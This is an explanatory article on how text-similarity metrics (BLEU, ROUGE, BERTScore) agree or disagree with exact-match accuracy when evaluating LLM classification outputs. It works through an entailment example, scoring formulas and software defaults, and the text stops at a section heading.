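# Text-similarity metrics and exact-match accuracy in the evaluation of LLM outputs

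## What does it mean for a similarity score to agree with exact match?

To measure how well a large language model (LLM) does a task, evaluators give it many questions with known answers and compare its replies with those answers. They can give credit only if the two texts are the same, or they can compute a similarity score, a number that rises as the texts become more alike. The best-known similarity scores, BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, come from research on translations, summaries and other long texts, where two good versions seldom use the same words.

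Both kinds of score are commonly used. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) tested a method for choosing among language models on 23 datasets. They used exact match for some tasks and BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore for others.

An evaluator can apply a similarity score to a classification task, where the model only has to name a category. The software returns a score, often a high one, even when the category is wrong, which raises the question of whether similarity scores agree with exact match. The answer depends on how the evaluator defines agreement and what they treat as the truth.

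### A running example

The reference is the answer the evaluator considers correct. The output is the text the model produced. In a classification task, the answer must come from a fixed list of categories called the label set.

Natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences relate, provides an example. Sentence A is "The dog is barking" and sentence B is "The dog is barking loudly". If B is true, A must be true, so the reference is "B entails A". The other possible labels are "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A", which means that B neither implies A nor rules it out. Four models reply as follows.

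| | Output | Exact match | Right in meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B entails A | 1 | yes |
| 2 | B contradicts A | 0 | no |
| 3 | A entails B | 0 | no |
| 4 | A follows from B | 0 | yes |

Output 3 has the relation backwards, because a dog can bark without barking loudly. Output 4 means exactly what the reference means but uses words that are not in the label set.

### Exact match and parsed accuracy

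Exact match is 1 if the output equals the reference and 0 otherwise. Evaluators nearly always clean both texts before comparing them, a step called normalisation. The usual method goes back to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset whose scoring ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and accepts a match with any of several reference answers. *BOS Summary* (2026) similarly lower-cases everything, strips punctuation and articles, collapses repeated spaces, and keeps the best score over the available references.

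An exact-match figure means little unless the reader knows which matching rule produced it, because some rules are looser than others. *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023) uses "exact match" for comparing the raw strings, "quasi-exact match" for comparing them after normalisation, and "quasi-prefix" match for a version that only requires the output to begin with the reference. If the reference is "B entails A", the output "B entails A, since loud barking is barking" scores 0 on quasi-exact match and 1 on the prefix version. "B entails A is false" would get the same scores, even though it contradicts the reference.

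Normalisation can also introduce errors. In the running example, lower-casing turns the name of sentence A into "a", which the article rule then deletes. The reference becomes "b entails", and the outputs become "b entails", "b contradicts", "entails b" and "follows from b". The scores stay at 1, 0, 0, 0 only because the remaining words still differ. On a multiple-choice test whose right answer is "A", the same rule reduces the reference to an empty string, which a model could match by writing nothing. Rules written for English can also cause problems in other languages. Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues (2026), in *IndoNutriQA*, an Indonesian benchmark of clinical nutrition questions, note that normalisation derived from SQuAD has a side effect on exact match that is specific to Indonesian.

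Exact-match accuracy is the share of outputs that score 1. In the example it is one in four, or 25%.

Models often wrap a label in other text ("The answer is: B entails A."), and exact match gives such an output 0. Many evaluators therefore extract the label before checking it. Parsed accuracy is the share of outputs whose extracted label is correct. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) describes a typical extraction routine. The routine strips spaces and punctuation, looks for a structured "answer" field, tries to match an option's letter or text, and scans for a prefix such as "Answer:". If these steps fail, it compares the remaining text with the label set, exactly or approximately, and assigns "other" if nothing matches. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) instead uses a language model as the parser and includes the closed list of possible values in its prompt.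 Human checks found this parser to be 95% to 99% accurate, depending on the task.

The choice of parser matters for output 4. A string-matching parser will probably label "A follows from B" as "other", while a language model given the label set may well map it to "B entails A". A parser that accepts approximate matches could also map output 3, which is wrong, to the correct label, since the two differ only in word order.

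A parser that often fails can also create spurious differences between models or conditions. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of how models behave when their inputs or outputs are compressed, marks an answer wrong if the parser cannot extract it. In 45 of its 80 combinations of dataset, model and condition, the parser recovered fewer than 95% of the uncompressed answers. In the worst case, it recovered 3.7%, and compression seemed to raise accuracy by five percentage points.

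### What similarity scores compare

Software splits text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. For example, the reference "B entails A" contains two 2-grams, "B entails" and "entails A". BLEU and ROUGE are n-gram metrics, which count the words or word sequences that two texts share.

An embedding is a list of numbers by which a neural network represents a token, arranged so that tokens with similar uses get similar lists. BERTScore works with contextual embeddings, in which a word's list also depends on the sentence around it. To compare two embeddings u and v, it takes their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

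cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. GPTScore, in its original sense, is instead based on the probability that a language model assigns to a text.

Output 3 contains every word of the reference and no others, while Output 4 shares only "A" and "B" with the reference. So a score based on shared words will tend to be higher for Output 3, the wrong answer, than for Output 4, the right one.

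### Three targets

Researchers evaluate similarity scores against three targets, and they often call all of them "accuracy" or "correctness".

One way to evaluate a similarity score is to compare it with exact match, or with the classification accuracy derived from exact match. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) plotted ROUGE-L against the accuracy of several models on tasks with very short answers. The two correlated closely enough that the paper called ROUGE-L a good proxy for accuracy in classification.

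Other researchers use human judgments of correctness, so that a correct answer counts even if its wording is unexpected. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had one person label 900 answers from three models for *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, checking outside sources when the reference wasn't enough to decide. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed well.

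Human labels are expensive, so much recent work instead uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade the output. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured ROUGE-L against the judgments of GPT-4o-mini. It first compared the judge with three human annotators on 200 answers, and the judge agreed with the humans far more closely than ROUGE did. But the sample deliberately favored answers on which ROUGE and the judge conflicted, so these agreement figures do not describe ordinary answers.

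The targets can rank the same models differently. On the 137 test questions of *IndoNutriQA*, whose reference answers are free prose, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest exact match, at 16.79%. GPT-4o-mini scored no higher than 1.46%, yet it ranked first when an LLM judge graded the answers on a five-point scale. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, though Fatyanosa and colleagues looked for a bias towards its own answers and detected none. Three nutrition experts then graded a sample. The judge's agreement with them was 0.705 on factuality, not far below the experts' 0.780 agreement with each other, but only 0.133 on clinical safety. A similarity score that tracks one of these targets well could therefore easily fail to track another.

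### Measures of agreement

Suppose a similarity score gives the four outputs of the running example 1.00, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70. These invented numbers are enough to show what each common statistic does.

The simplest approach is to pick a threshold, say 0.80, and pass every output that reaches it. A false positive is then a wrong output that passes, and a false negative is a right output that fails. Here outputs 1, 2 and 3 pass and output 4 fails. (Readers of the hallucination literature should watch the direction: for Valjakka and colleagues "positive" means hallucinated, so their false positive is a right answer flagged as wrong.)

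Once a threshold has turned scores into verdicts, one can count how often they match the target. Raw agreement flatters a score when one verdict dominates. If 90% of a model's answers are right, a metric that passes everything agrees with the target 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

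Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its overall rate of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the metric that passes everything. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with a human coder on 72.14% of items, but κ was only 0.31. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 60%.

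Pearson's correlation (r) needs no threshold. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It can be high even when the two sets have very different values, which is a serious limitation here. If every right answer scored 1.00 and every wrong answer scored 0.90, the correlation with exact match would be 1, but a reader who saw 0.90 on a wrong label would be misled. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about LLM judges with a hypothetical judge that marks 0.3 points too low throughout. That judge has a correlation of 0.95 with human graders but a κ of only 0.45.

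Rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of items, without assuming a linear relationship. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of item pairs that the two scores order alike minus the share they order differently, so it also ranges from −1 to 1.

Pairwise ranking accuracy is closely related and easier to interpret. It is the share of pairs of better and worse answers in which the metric scores the better one higher. Random guessing would get 50%. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) sorted answers into eight classes from exact to contradictory, using LLM-assisted labels that humans partly checked. On their pairs, BLEU scored 51.6%, ROUGE-L 55.4% and BERTScore 56.2%. Pairwise accuracy can also be used to compare whole systems. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021)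 found that BLEU ranked 74.6% of 3,344 pairs of translation systems in the same order as human raters did.

The table applies these statistics to the invented scores. The last column is based on a hypothetical LLM judge that misses the reversed word order in output 3 and marks that output correct.

| | Exact match (1, 0, 0, 0) | Human correctness (1, 0, 0, 1) | LLM judge (1, 0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
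| False positives at 0.80 | 2 of 3 wrong outputs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| False negatives at 0.80 | 0 of 1 right output | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Cohen's κ at 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Pearson's r | 0.57 | −0.33 | −0.06 |
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | 100% | 50% | 67% |

The similarity scores are the same in every column. They rank the outputs perfectly when measured against exact match but no better than chance when measured against human correctness. Even within the exact-match column the statistics differ, because the ranking is perfect but a threshold of 0.80 mislabels two outputs.

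### Single outputs and whole models

Two scores agree at the item level if they lead to the same verdict on each output. But most evaluators want to know which model is better, so they average scores over the whole test. Two scores agree at the system level if these averages put the models in the same order. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) describes the usual calculations. To measure item-level agreement, evaluators correlate the two scores across the models' answers to each question, then average the correlations over all questions. To measure system-level agreement, they average each model's scores first, then correlate the averages.

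A metric can agree with exact match at the system level, ranking models in the same order, even if it misclassifies many individual outputs. Suppose model X answers 80% of questions correctly and model Y 60%, and the metric misclassifies 30% of outputs at random. It will pass about 62% of X's outputs and 54% of Y's, so X still ranks higher, although the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 8.

A metric can also agree with exact match on almost every output and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose X answers 810 of 1,000 questions correctly and Y answers 800, and the metric errs on 30 of the 2,000 outputs. If all 30 are wrong answers by Y that reuse the reference's wording, the metric passes 830 of Y's outputs and 810 of X's. It therefore ranks Y above X, despite agreeing with exact match on 98.5% of outputs.

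Both patterns occur in real data. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that in machine translation, BLEU correlated with human ratings above 0.9 across systems translating into English but below 0.5 across single sentences. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found the opposite for BERTScore on one set of dialogues, where it had the highest correlation with human ratings of single replies but did poorly at ranking the systems that wrote them.

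A recent experiment shows that weak agreement on individual items can coexist with strong agreement on system rankings, though it used LLM judges in place of similarity scores and human preference in place of correctness. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-decide 4,000 contests between nine chat systems in which a user had already voted for the better reply. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched the individual votes only weakly (κ = 0.30) but ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of systems as the voters did (τ = 0.889). GPT-6 Luna had a κ of 0.05 and a τ of 0.17, or about 21 of 36 pairs, which is barely better than guessing. Some of the weak item-level agreement probably arises because one person's vote is a noisy standard. Averaging removes that sort of noise but does not correct a judge's consistent bias towards certain systems.

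System-level correlation also depends on which systems are compared. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a high correlation is easier to reach with many systems of widely differing quality, because almost any score can separate a very bad system from a very good one. A metric can therefore have a high correlation and still be unable to separate the two best models.

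## How do BLEU and ROUGE score a wrong label?

BLEU and ROUGE were designed to score translations and summaries, not labels. Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM developed BLEU in 2001 on the principle that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional's. In 2004, Lin's *ROUGE* applied the same idea to summaries. The alternative was to pay people to read the summaries, and Lin cites an estimate that even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of one summarisation contest would take more than 3,000 hours.

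Translations and summaries are usually many words long, so one odd word seldom ruins them, but a single word can be the whole answer in a label.

### The BLEU formula

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. For n-grams of length n:

pₙ = (clipped count of matching n-grams) / (number of n-grams in the output)

"Clipped" means that an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Against the reference "B entails A", the output "entails entails entails" has a 1-gram precision of 1/3 with clipping and 1 without it.

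The standard version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the output in tokens and r is the length of the reference. BLEU includes the penalty because precision alone would favor very short outputs. The one-word output "B" has a 1-gram precision of 1 against "B entails A", but its brevity penalty is exp(1 − 3), or about 0.14.

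A geometric mean is 0 if any factor is 0, so an output that shares no four-word sequence with its reference gets a BLEU of 0 unless the software adds a correction. *WILSON* (2026), a study of models that write diagnostic text about pathology images, observes that BLEU-4 approaches zero on long captions unless the wording closely follows the reference. It therefore treats BLEU-4 as a measure of copied wording, not of correct diagnosis.

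### The ROUGE formulas

Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. Papers now usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for LLM-assisted peer review, reports ROUGE this way, using the Python library rouge_score. For ROUGE-1, which counts single words, the formula reduces to something easy to work out by hand:

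ROUGE-1 = 2 × (matching words) / (words in output + words in reference)

ROUGE-L replaces the count of matching words with the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (words in output + words in reference)

ROUGE-L can never exceed ROUGE-1, since the words in the subsequence are also matching words.

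Lin argued for ROUGE-L with an example about word order. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares exactly one 2-gram with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L is better because it gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.50, but 0.50 is still a lot of credit for a sentence that reverses who killed whom. The correct paraphrase "the gunman was killed by police" would get only 0.40.

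### The running example, scored

Output 2, "B contradicts A", and the reference, "B entails A", each have three words and share two of them, "B" and "A", in the same order. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are therefore both 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67.

Output 3, "A entails B", contains all three words of the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1.00. No two of those words appear in the same order as in the reference, so the longest common subsequence is one word and ROUGE-L is 2 × 1 / 6 = 0.33.

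Output 4, "A follows from B", has four words, and the reference has three. They share two words, but in reverse order, so ROUGE-1 is 2 × 2 / 7 = 0.57 and ROUGE-L is 2 × 1 / 7 = 0.29.

| | Output | Exact match | Right in meaning? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B entails A | 1 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | B contradicts A | 0 | no | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | A entails B | 0 | no | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
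| 4 | A follows from B | 0 | yes | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

ROUGE-L ranks the exact match first, but it ranks both wrong answers above the correct paraphrase. Its pairwise accuracy at ranking correct answers above wrong ones is 50% on these four outputs, the same as guessing.

ROUGE-2 gives the same scores as exact match here, but only because the changed word is in the middle of a three-word label, where it breaks both 2-grams. If the labels were "A and B agree" and "A and B conflict", a wrong answer would keep two of its three 2-grams and score 0.67. ROUGE-2 is undefined for a one-word label, which has no 2-grams.

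Extra text around a correct label can lower its score to that of a wrong label. "The answer is B entails A" has six words, three of which match, so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 3 / 9 = 0.67. The bare wrong label "B contradicts A" gets the same score. An evaluator who sees 0.67 can't tell whether the model chose the wrong category or wrote a short introduction before the right one.

### BLEU on labels of fewer than four words

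A three-word text contains no four-word sequences, so p₄ is 0/0 and the BLEU score is undefined. Programmers have handled this case in different ways.

This problem is best documented in sacreBLEU, a standard BLEU implementation in translation research. According to a comment in its *bleu.py*, systems get no credit when sentences are shorter than the maximum n-gram length. An option called effective order remedies this by stopping at the longest n-gram the output contains. It is off by default, but when someone scores a single sentence, the program prints a recommendation to turn it on. Hugging Face's sacreBLEU wrapper keeps the same default, and its documentation gives the same advice.

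Smoothing, the other common remedy, replaces zero counts with small positive numbers so that one missing n-gram length does not reduce the whole score to 0. The Python toolkit NLTK offers several smoothing methods. By default, Lee, Li and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score* replaces a zero precision with the smallest positive number the computer can represent at full precision, which leaves the score practically at 0. An option called auto_reweigh instead spreads the weights over the n-gram lengths that exist.

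Texar-PyTorch's *Source code for texar.torch.evals.bleu* smooths by adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision, including p₁. A wrong one-word label that shares nothing with the reference then has p₁ = (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The label contains no 2-, 3- or 4-grams, so the other three precisions are each (0 + 1) / (0 + 1) = 1. The BLEU score is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions, which is 0.84.

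The table gives scores derived from each program's code for a one-word reference. "Right" means the output is that word, and "wrong" means it is a different single word. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Program | Setting | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| sacreBLEU | default | 0 | 0 |
| sacreBLEU | effective order on | 1 | 0 |
| sacreBLEU | add-k smoothing | 1 | 0 |
| NLTK | default | practically 0 | 0 |
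| NLTK | smoothing method 1 | 0.18 | 0 |
| NLTK | smoothing method 3 | 0.35 | 0 |
| NLTK | smoothing method 2 | 0.59 | 0 |
| NLTK | auto_reweigh on | 1 | 0 |
| Texar-PyTorch | no smoothing | 0 | 0 |
| Texar-PyTorch | smoothing on | 1 | 0.84 |

Turning on smoothing does not always help. The evaluation library MMEval returns 0 if any n-gram length has no match, and it checks this before smoothing. With the usual four n-gram lengths, a test of only one-word labels would score 0 with or without smoothing.

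The defaults can score a wrong answer above a right one. In the running example, sacreBLEU's default settings give 0 to output 1, the exact match, because its three words contain no 4-gram. Output 4 has four words, so it contains one 4-gram. That 4-gram doesn't match, but the default smoothing replaces the resulting zero with a positive number, so output 4 gets 0.19.

BLEU was designed to score whole collections of text. The software adds up the n-gram counts of all outputs before dividing, so one longer output can supply the 4-grams that shorter ones lack. Hugging Face's documentation for its BLEU function gives an example with two outputs, "hello there general kenobi" and "foo bar foobar", each identical to one of its references. Together they score 1 because the longer output contains a single 4-gram. Without smoothing, "foo bar foobar" would score 0 on its own.

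On a classification test, this pooling can give a less accurate model a higher score. Suppose one model produced all four outputs of the running example, so its exact-match accuracy is 25%. Under sacreBLEU's default rules, its BLEU over the collection is 0.36. A model that correctly answered "B entails A" all four times would get 0.

Some evaluators use shorter n-grams instead. *MemPrivacy* (2026), which tests a privacy-preserving memory system for AI agents, reports BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 along with accuracy. BLEU-1 is defined even for one-word labels, but like ROUGE-1 it ignores word order, so it gives the reversed output 3 a perfect score. BLEU-2 partly accounts for word order but is undefined for one-word labels.

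A BLEU score on short labels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which program and settings produced it. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L do not have this problem because they are defined for any text of at least one word.

### Labels that share words

ROUGE-L gives a wrong label partial credit when it shares words with the correct one. If two labels have m and n words and share k of them in the same order, giving one when the other is correct scores 2k / (m + n). This is 0 when the labels share no words, as with "positive" and "negative". If no two labels in the set share a word and the model always answers with a bare label from the set, ROUGE-L equals exact match.

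*How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) reports label sets where this fails. The paper compares ROUGE-L with human ratings of correctness for Llama 2 and other models of that period. On short English answers the two mostly agreed, except on some tasks whose possible answers overlap. One of these is the task behind the running example, where any wrong answer from the label set scores about 0.66, as output 2 does.

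Their other example is a cause-and-effect task with the labels "Plausible" and "Not Plausible". The two labels have three words in total and share one, so confusing them also loses only a third of the score (2 × 1 / 3 = 0.67), even though one label is the negation of the other.

The result would be worse under Lin's original recall-based scoring. If the reference is "Plausible" and the output is "Not Plausible", the output contains every word of the reference, so its recall is 1. The opposite mistake, answering "Plausible" when the reference is "Not Plausible", gets 0.5.

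High scores for wrong labels also distort averages. The average similarity score that wrong answers receive may be called the wrong-answer floor. If a is a model's exact-match accuracy, f is the floor, and every exact match scores 1, then:

average ROUGE-L = a + (1 − a) × f

On the entailment labels, f is 0.67 for a model that always answers from the label set, so a model that is always wrong averages 0.67 and one that is right half the time averages 0.83. On a task with the labels "positive" and "negative", f is 0, so a model that is right 80% of the time averages 0.80, which is lower than the score for being right half the time on entailment. For this reason, Doostmohammadi and colleagues warn against averaging ROUGE-L across tasks, since a baseline that is always wrong could look much better than it is.

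The minimum score for a wrong answer depends on the labels' spelling as much as on their meaning. If the cause-and-effect task used "Implausible" instead of "Not Plausible", its labels would share no whole word and a wrong answer would score 0. The models' average ROUGE-L could then fall even if their accuracy stayed the same.

Software settings can also change a wrong label's score. Doostmohammadi and colleagues describe the entailment task using labels with underscores, such as "B_entails_A". A program that splits text only at spaces would treat each label as one word and give a wrong label 0. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* documentation describes a default that replaces every character other than a letter or digit with a space. This splits the label into three words and raises a wrong label's score to 0.67.

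### One wrong word in a longer answer

The more text surrounds a label, the less the label counts. Take an output of n words that is identical to its reference except for the one word that names the category. It has n − 1 matching words, and both texts have n words, so

ROUGE-1 = 2(n − 1) / (n + n) = (n − 1) / n

The other words keep their order, so ROUGE-L has the same value. It is 0.67 for a three-word answer, 0.90 for ten words, 0.95 for twenty and 0.99 for a hundred. The penalty for the wrong category approaches zero as the answer gets longer.

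A twenty-word reference might read, "After reading both sentences, I conclude that the relation of the second sentence to the first is one of entailment." An output that changes only the last word, to "contradiction", scores 0.95. The output "The second sentence entails the first" gives the right answer, but it has only six words, five of which match, so it scores 2 × 5 / (6 + 20) = 0.38.

BLEU penalizes a wrong label somewhat more, because one wrong word spoils every n-gram that contains it, and the size of the penalty depends on the word's position. At the end of a twenty-word answer, the wrong label belongs to just one n-gram of each length. The precisions are 19/20, 18/19, 17/18 and 16/17. Their product is 16/20, and BLEU-4 is the fourth root of that, 0.95. In the middle of the answer, the wrong word spoils four 4-grams instead of one, and BLEU-4 drops to 0.86, which is still too high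 to alert a reader to a wrong classification.

This dilution occurs only when the reference contains more than the label, such as a fixed sentence pattern or an explanation, and the model reproduces most of that wording. The model is likely to do so when the prompt prescribes a template or when developers have trained it on answers in the same style. If an evaluator extracts the label from both texts before scoring, n goes back to the length of the label and the dilution disappears.

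### What a perfect ROUGE score implies

If the output and reference are the same sequence of words, precision and recall are both 1, and so is F1. An exact match therefore always gets the maximum score on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, as long as the exact-match rule and the ROUGE program use the same cleaned text. If the exact-match rule drops articles and the ROUGE program keeps them, "the dog" and "dog" count as an exact match but have a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.67.

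Under the same condition, a ROUGE-L below 1 proves that the output is not an exact match. But an output with a high score can still have the wrong label, as the 0.95 for "contradiction" shows, and so can an output with a score of 1. ROUGE-1 is 1 whenever the two texts contain the same words equally often, in any order, which is why "A entails B" scores 1.

ROUGE-L is stricter, since it reaches 1 only if the words and their order are identical, but it compares the words after the program has cleaned the text. *WILSON* first applies stemming, which cuts off word endings, so "entails" and "entailed" count as the same word. This is usually harmless, but removing punctuation is riskier when a symbol carries meaning. For example, a sentiment task might use the labels −1, 0 and 1, with an ordinary hyphen as the minus sign. Lightning AI documents a default that replaces the hyphen with a space, so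 an output of −1 against a reference of 1 gets a perfect ROUGE-L score for the opposite sentiment.

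## Why does BERTScore rate wrong answers so highly?

BLEU and ROUGE give no credit for synonyms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores the wrong paraphrase "people like visiting places abroad" above the correct "consumers prefer imported cars", because it shares two words with the reference instead of one. BERTScore compares embeddings instead of spellings, so it gives "imported" credit for matching "foreign". But it also gives "contradicts" credit for matching "entails", so a wrong answer can score highly.

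### The algorithm

A neural network called an encoder, usually BERT or one of its successors, turns each token of the reference and of the output into a contextual embedding. Zhang and colleagues take the embeddings from one of the encoder's middle layers because those correlated best with human ratings. For RoBERTa-large, the encoder they recommend for English, this is layer 17 of 24.

The software then computes the cosine similarity between every reference token and every output token. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for output 2 of the running example, "B contradicts A".

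| Reference token | B | contradicts | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| entails | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| A | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

Even the two B's do not reach 1, because a contextual embedding depends on the rest of the sentence and the sentences differ.

Next comes greedy matching, in which each token takes the highest cosine it can find in the other text. Two tokens may choose the same partner. Recall R averages these best cosines over the tokens of the reference, and precision P averages them over the tokens of the output:

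R = (1 / number of reference tokens) × Σ (best cosine of each reference token)

P = (1 / number of output tokens) × Σ (best cosine of each output token)

F1 combines precision and recall as it does in ROUGE.

In the table, the highest cosine similarities are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.98 in both directions. Precision and recall are therefore both 2.86 / 3, which gives an F1 of 0.953. The same wrong answer scored 0.67 on ROUGE-L.

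Greedy matching ignores position, so word order affects the score only by changing the embeddings. Output 3, "A entails B", contains every word in the reference, so it will probably also score very high.

BERTScore has an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more. The weight of a token w is its inverse document frequency (idf):

idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w)

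On the entailment task, every reference contains "A" and "B", so both get a weight of −log 1 = 0 and only the middle word counts. This lowers the F1 of output 2 from 0.953 to 0.90. The weighting removes the effect of the words around the label, but it can't lower the cosine between "entails" and "contradicts". Zhang and colleagues found that the weighting helped a little on some translation data and not at all on other data, and they left it off in most of their experiments.

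The last step, also optional, is baseline rescaling:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

The baseline b is the average BERTScore of a million pairs of random sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. With b = 0.83, output 2 gets (0.9533 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) = 0.73, and an exact match stays at 1. Because the formula is a straight line with a positive slope, it leaves every ranking and every Pearson correlation unchanged. Zhang and colleagues introduced the rescaling only to make the scores easier to read.

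### High scores for unrelated sentences

The baseline of 0.83 is realistic. In an example from the documentation of the standard software package, *bert-score 0.3.13*, rescaling turns a RoBERTa-large score of 0.959 into 0.759, which implies a baseline of 0.83. Two unrelated English sentences therefore score 0.83 on average. According to the package's release notes, as reproduced by PyUp, the range of scores with RoBERTa models is "exceedingly small", and good and bad examples get very similar scores even when they are ranked correctly.

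Readers who don't know that unrelated sentences can get high BERTScores can easily mistake a poor score for a good one. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports BERTScores of 83.3% to 84.8% for models whose answers shared very few words with the references, and treats these scores as high semantic alignment. If they are unrescaled RoBERTa-large scores, random pairs of sentences would score about as high.

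The baseline varies by encoder. Zhang and colleagues used a multilingual version of BERT to score translations into German and French, and their raw and rescaled scores imply baselines of about 0.61 and 0.63. *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a test of language models on Greek school examinations, reports a BERTScore of 0.70 for a completely wrong mathematics answer that an LLM judge graded 0. If the encoder's baseline was near 0.6, that score is not far above the score for unrelated text.

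*Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (Ouf, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the choice of encoder directly. A user story is a one-sentence description of what a software user wants and why. The researchers put together 60 pairs of stories: 20 with the same meaning and only a few different words, 20 with the same meaning but about half their words different, and 20 with different meanings. The target was therefore the researchers' own judgment of meaning.

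| Average score (0–100) | Same meaning, few changes | Same meaning, half the words changed | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, bert-base-uncased | 97 | 85 | 60 |
| BERTScore, RoBERTa-large | 99 | 96 | 81 |
| BERTScore, DeBERTa-large | 97 | 90 | 84 |
| BLEU | 90 | 65 | 56 |
| ROUGE-L | 89 | 55 | 50 |

Ouf and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large discriminate poorly, and chose bert-base-uncased. This may be too harsh on RoBERTa-large. If its scores are unrescaled, its average of 81 for stories with different meanings is below the average for random English sentences. Rescaling with b = 0.83 would then turn its three averages into 0.94, 0.76 and −0.12, a very wide gap between paraphrases and different meanings. The test was also fairly easy, because the stories with different meanings differed in more than one word. In one pair, encrypted storage for security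 became compression to save space.

Rescaling and a different encoder can spread the scores out without making them more informative. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) evaluates a system that reconstructs a text from a language model's internal activations. With rescaling and an encoder called deberta-xlarge-mnli, 90% of 240,000 candidate reconstructions scored between 0.10 and 0.85. But when the researchers trained the system to prefer reconstructions with higher BERTScores, an LLM judge rated its outputs slightly lower on preserving the source's gist and detail. Training on the judge's scores instead improved both ratings, even though BERTScore went down.

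### Words that fill the same slot

The high baseline makes all scores look high, but a wrong answer can score as high as a right one mainly because of how encoders learn. BERT learns largely by predicting a hidden word from the words around it. Both "great" and "terrible" are likely in "The novel is ___", so the encoder learns similar embeddings for them. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, call this the antonymy problem.

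Classification labels are an extreme case because the labels in a set all fit the same slot, such as "B ___ A" or "The sentiment is ___", and encoders tend to place such words close together. Two labels with no words in common score 0 against each other under ROUGE, but unrescaled BERTScore gives them the cosine between their embeddings, so the lowest score a wrong label can get depends on the encoder.

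Averaging then shrinks the remaining difference. Suppose an output of n tokens is identical to the reference except for one token, whose cosine with the right one is s. If all the other tokens match perfectly, precision, recall and F1 are all

F1 = 1 − (1 − s) / n

With s = 0, this formula reduces to the ROUGE formula for one wrong word, (n − 1) / n. With s = 0.90, a wrong label scores 0.90 on its own, 0.967 in a three-token answer and 0.995 in a twenty-token answer. Real scores are a little lower, because changing one word also shifts the embeddings of its neighbours.

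A right answer can also lose points for extra words. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the output is "The answer is B entails A", and that its three label words match words in the reference with a similarity of 0.97 and its three extra words with 0.80. Recall is 0.97, but precision is only 0.885, so F1 is 0.926, lower than the 0.953 for the bare wrong label. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows this effect in practice. The longer an output was relative to its reference, the lower its BERTScore tended to be (ρ = −0.37), while length did not affect a factual-correctness score from an LLM judge.

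### Early tests on sentiment and negation

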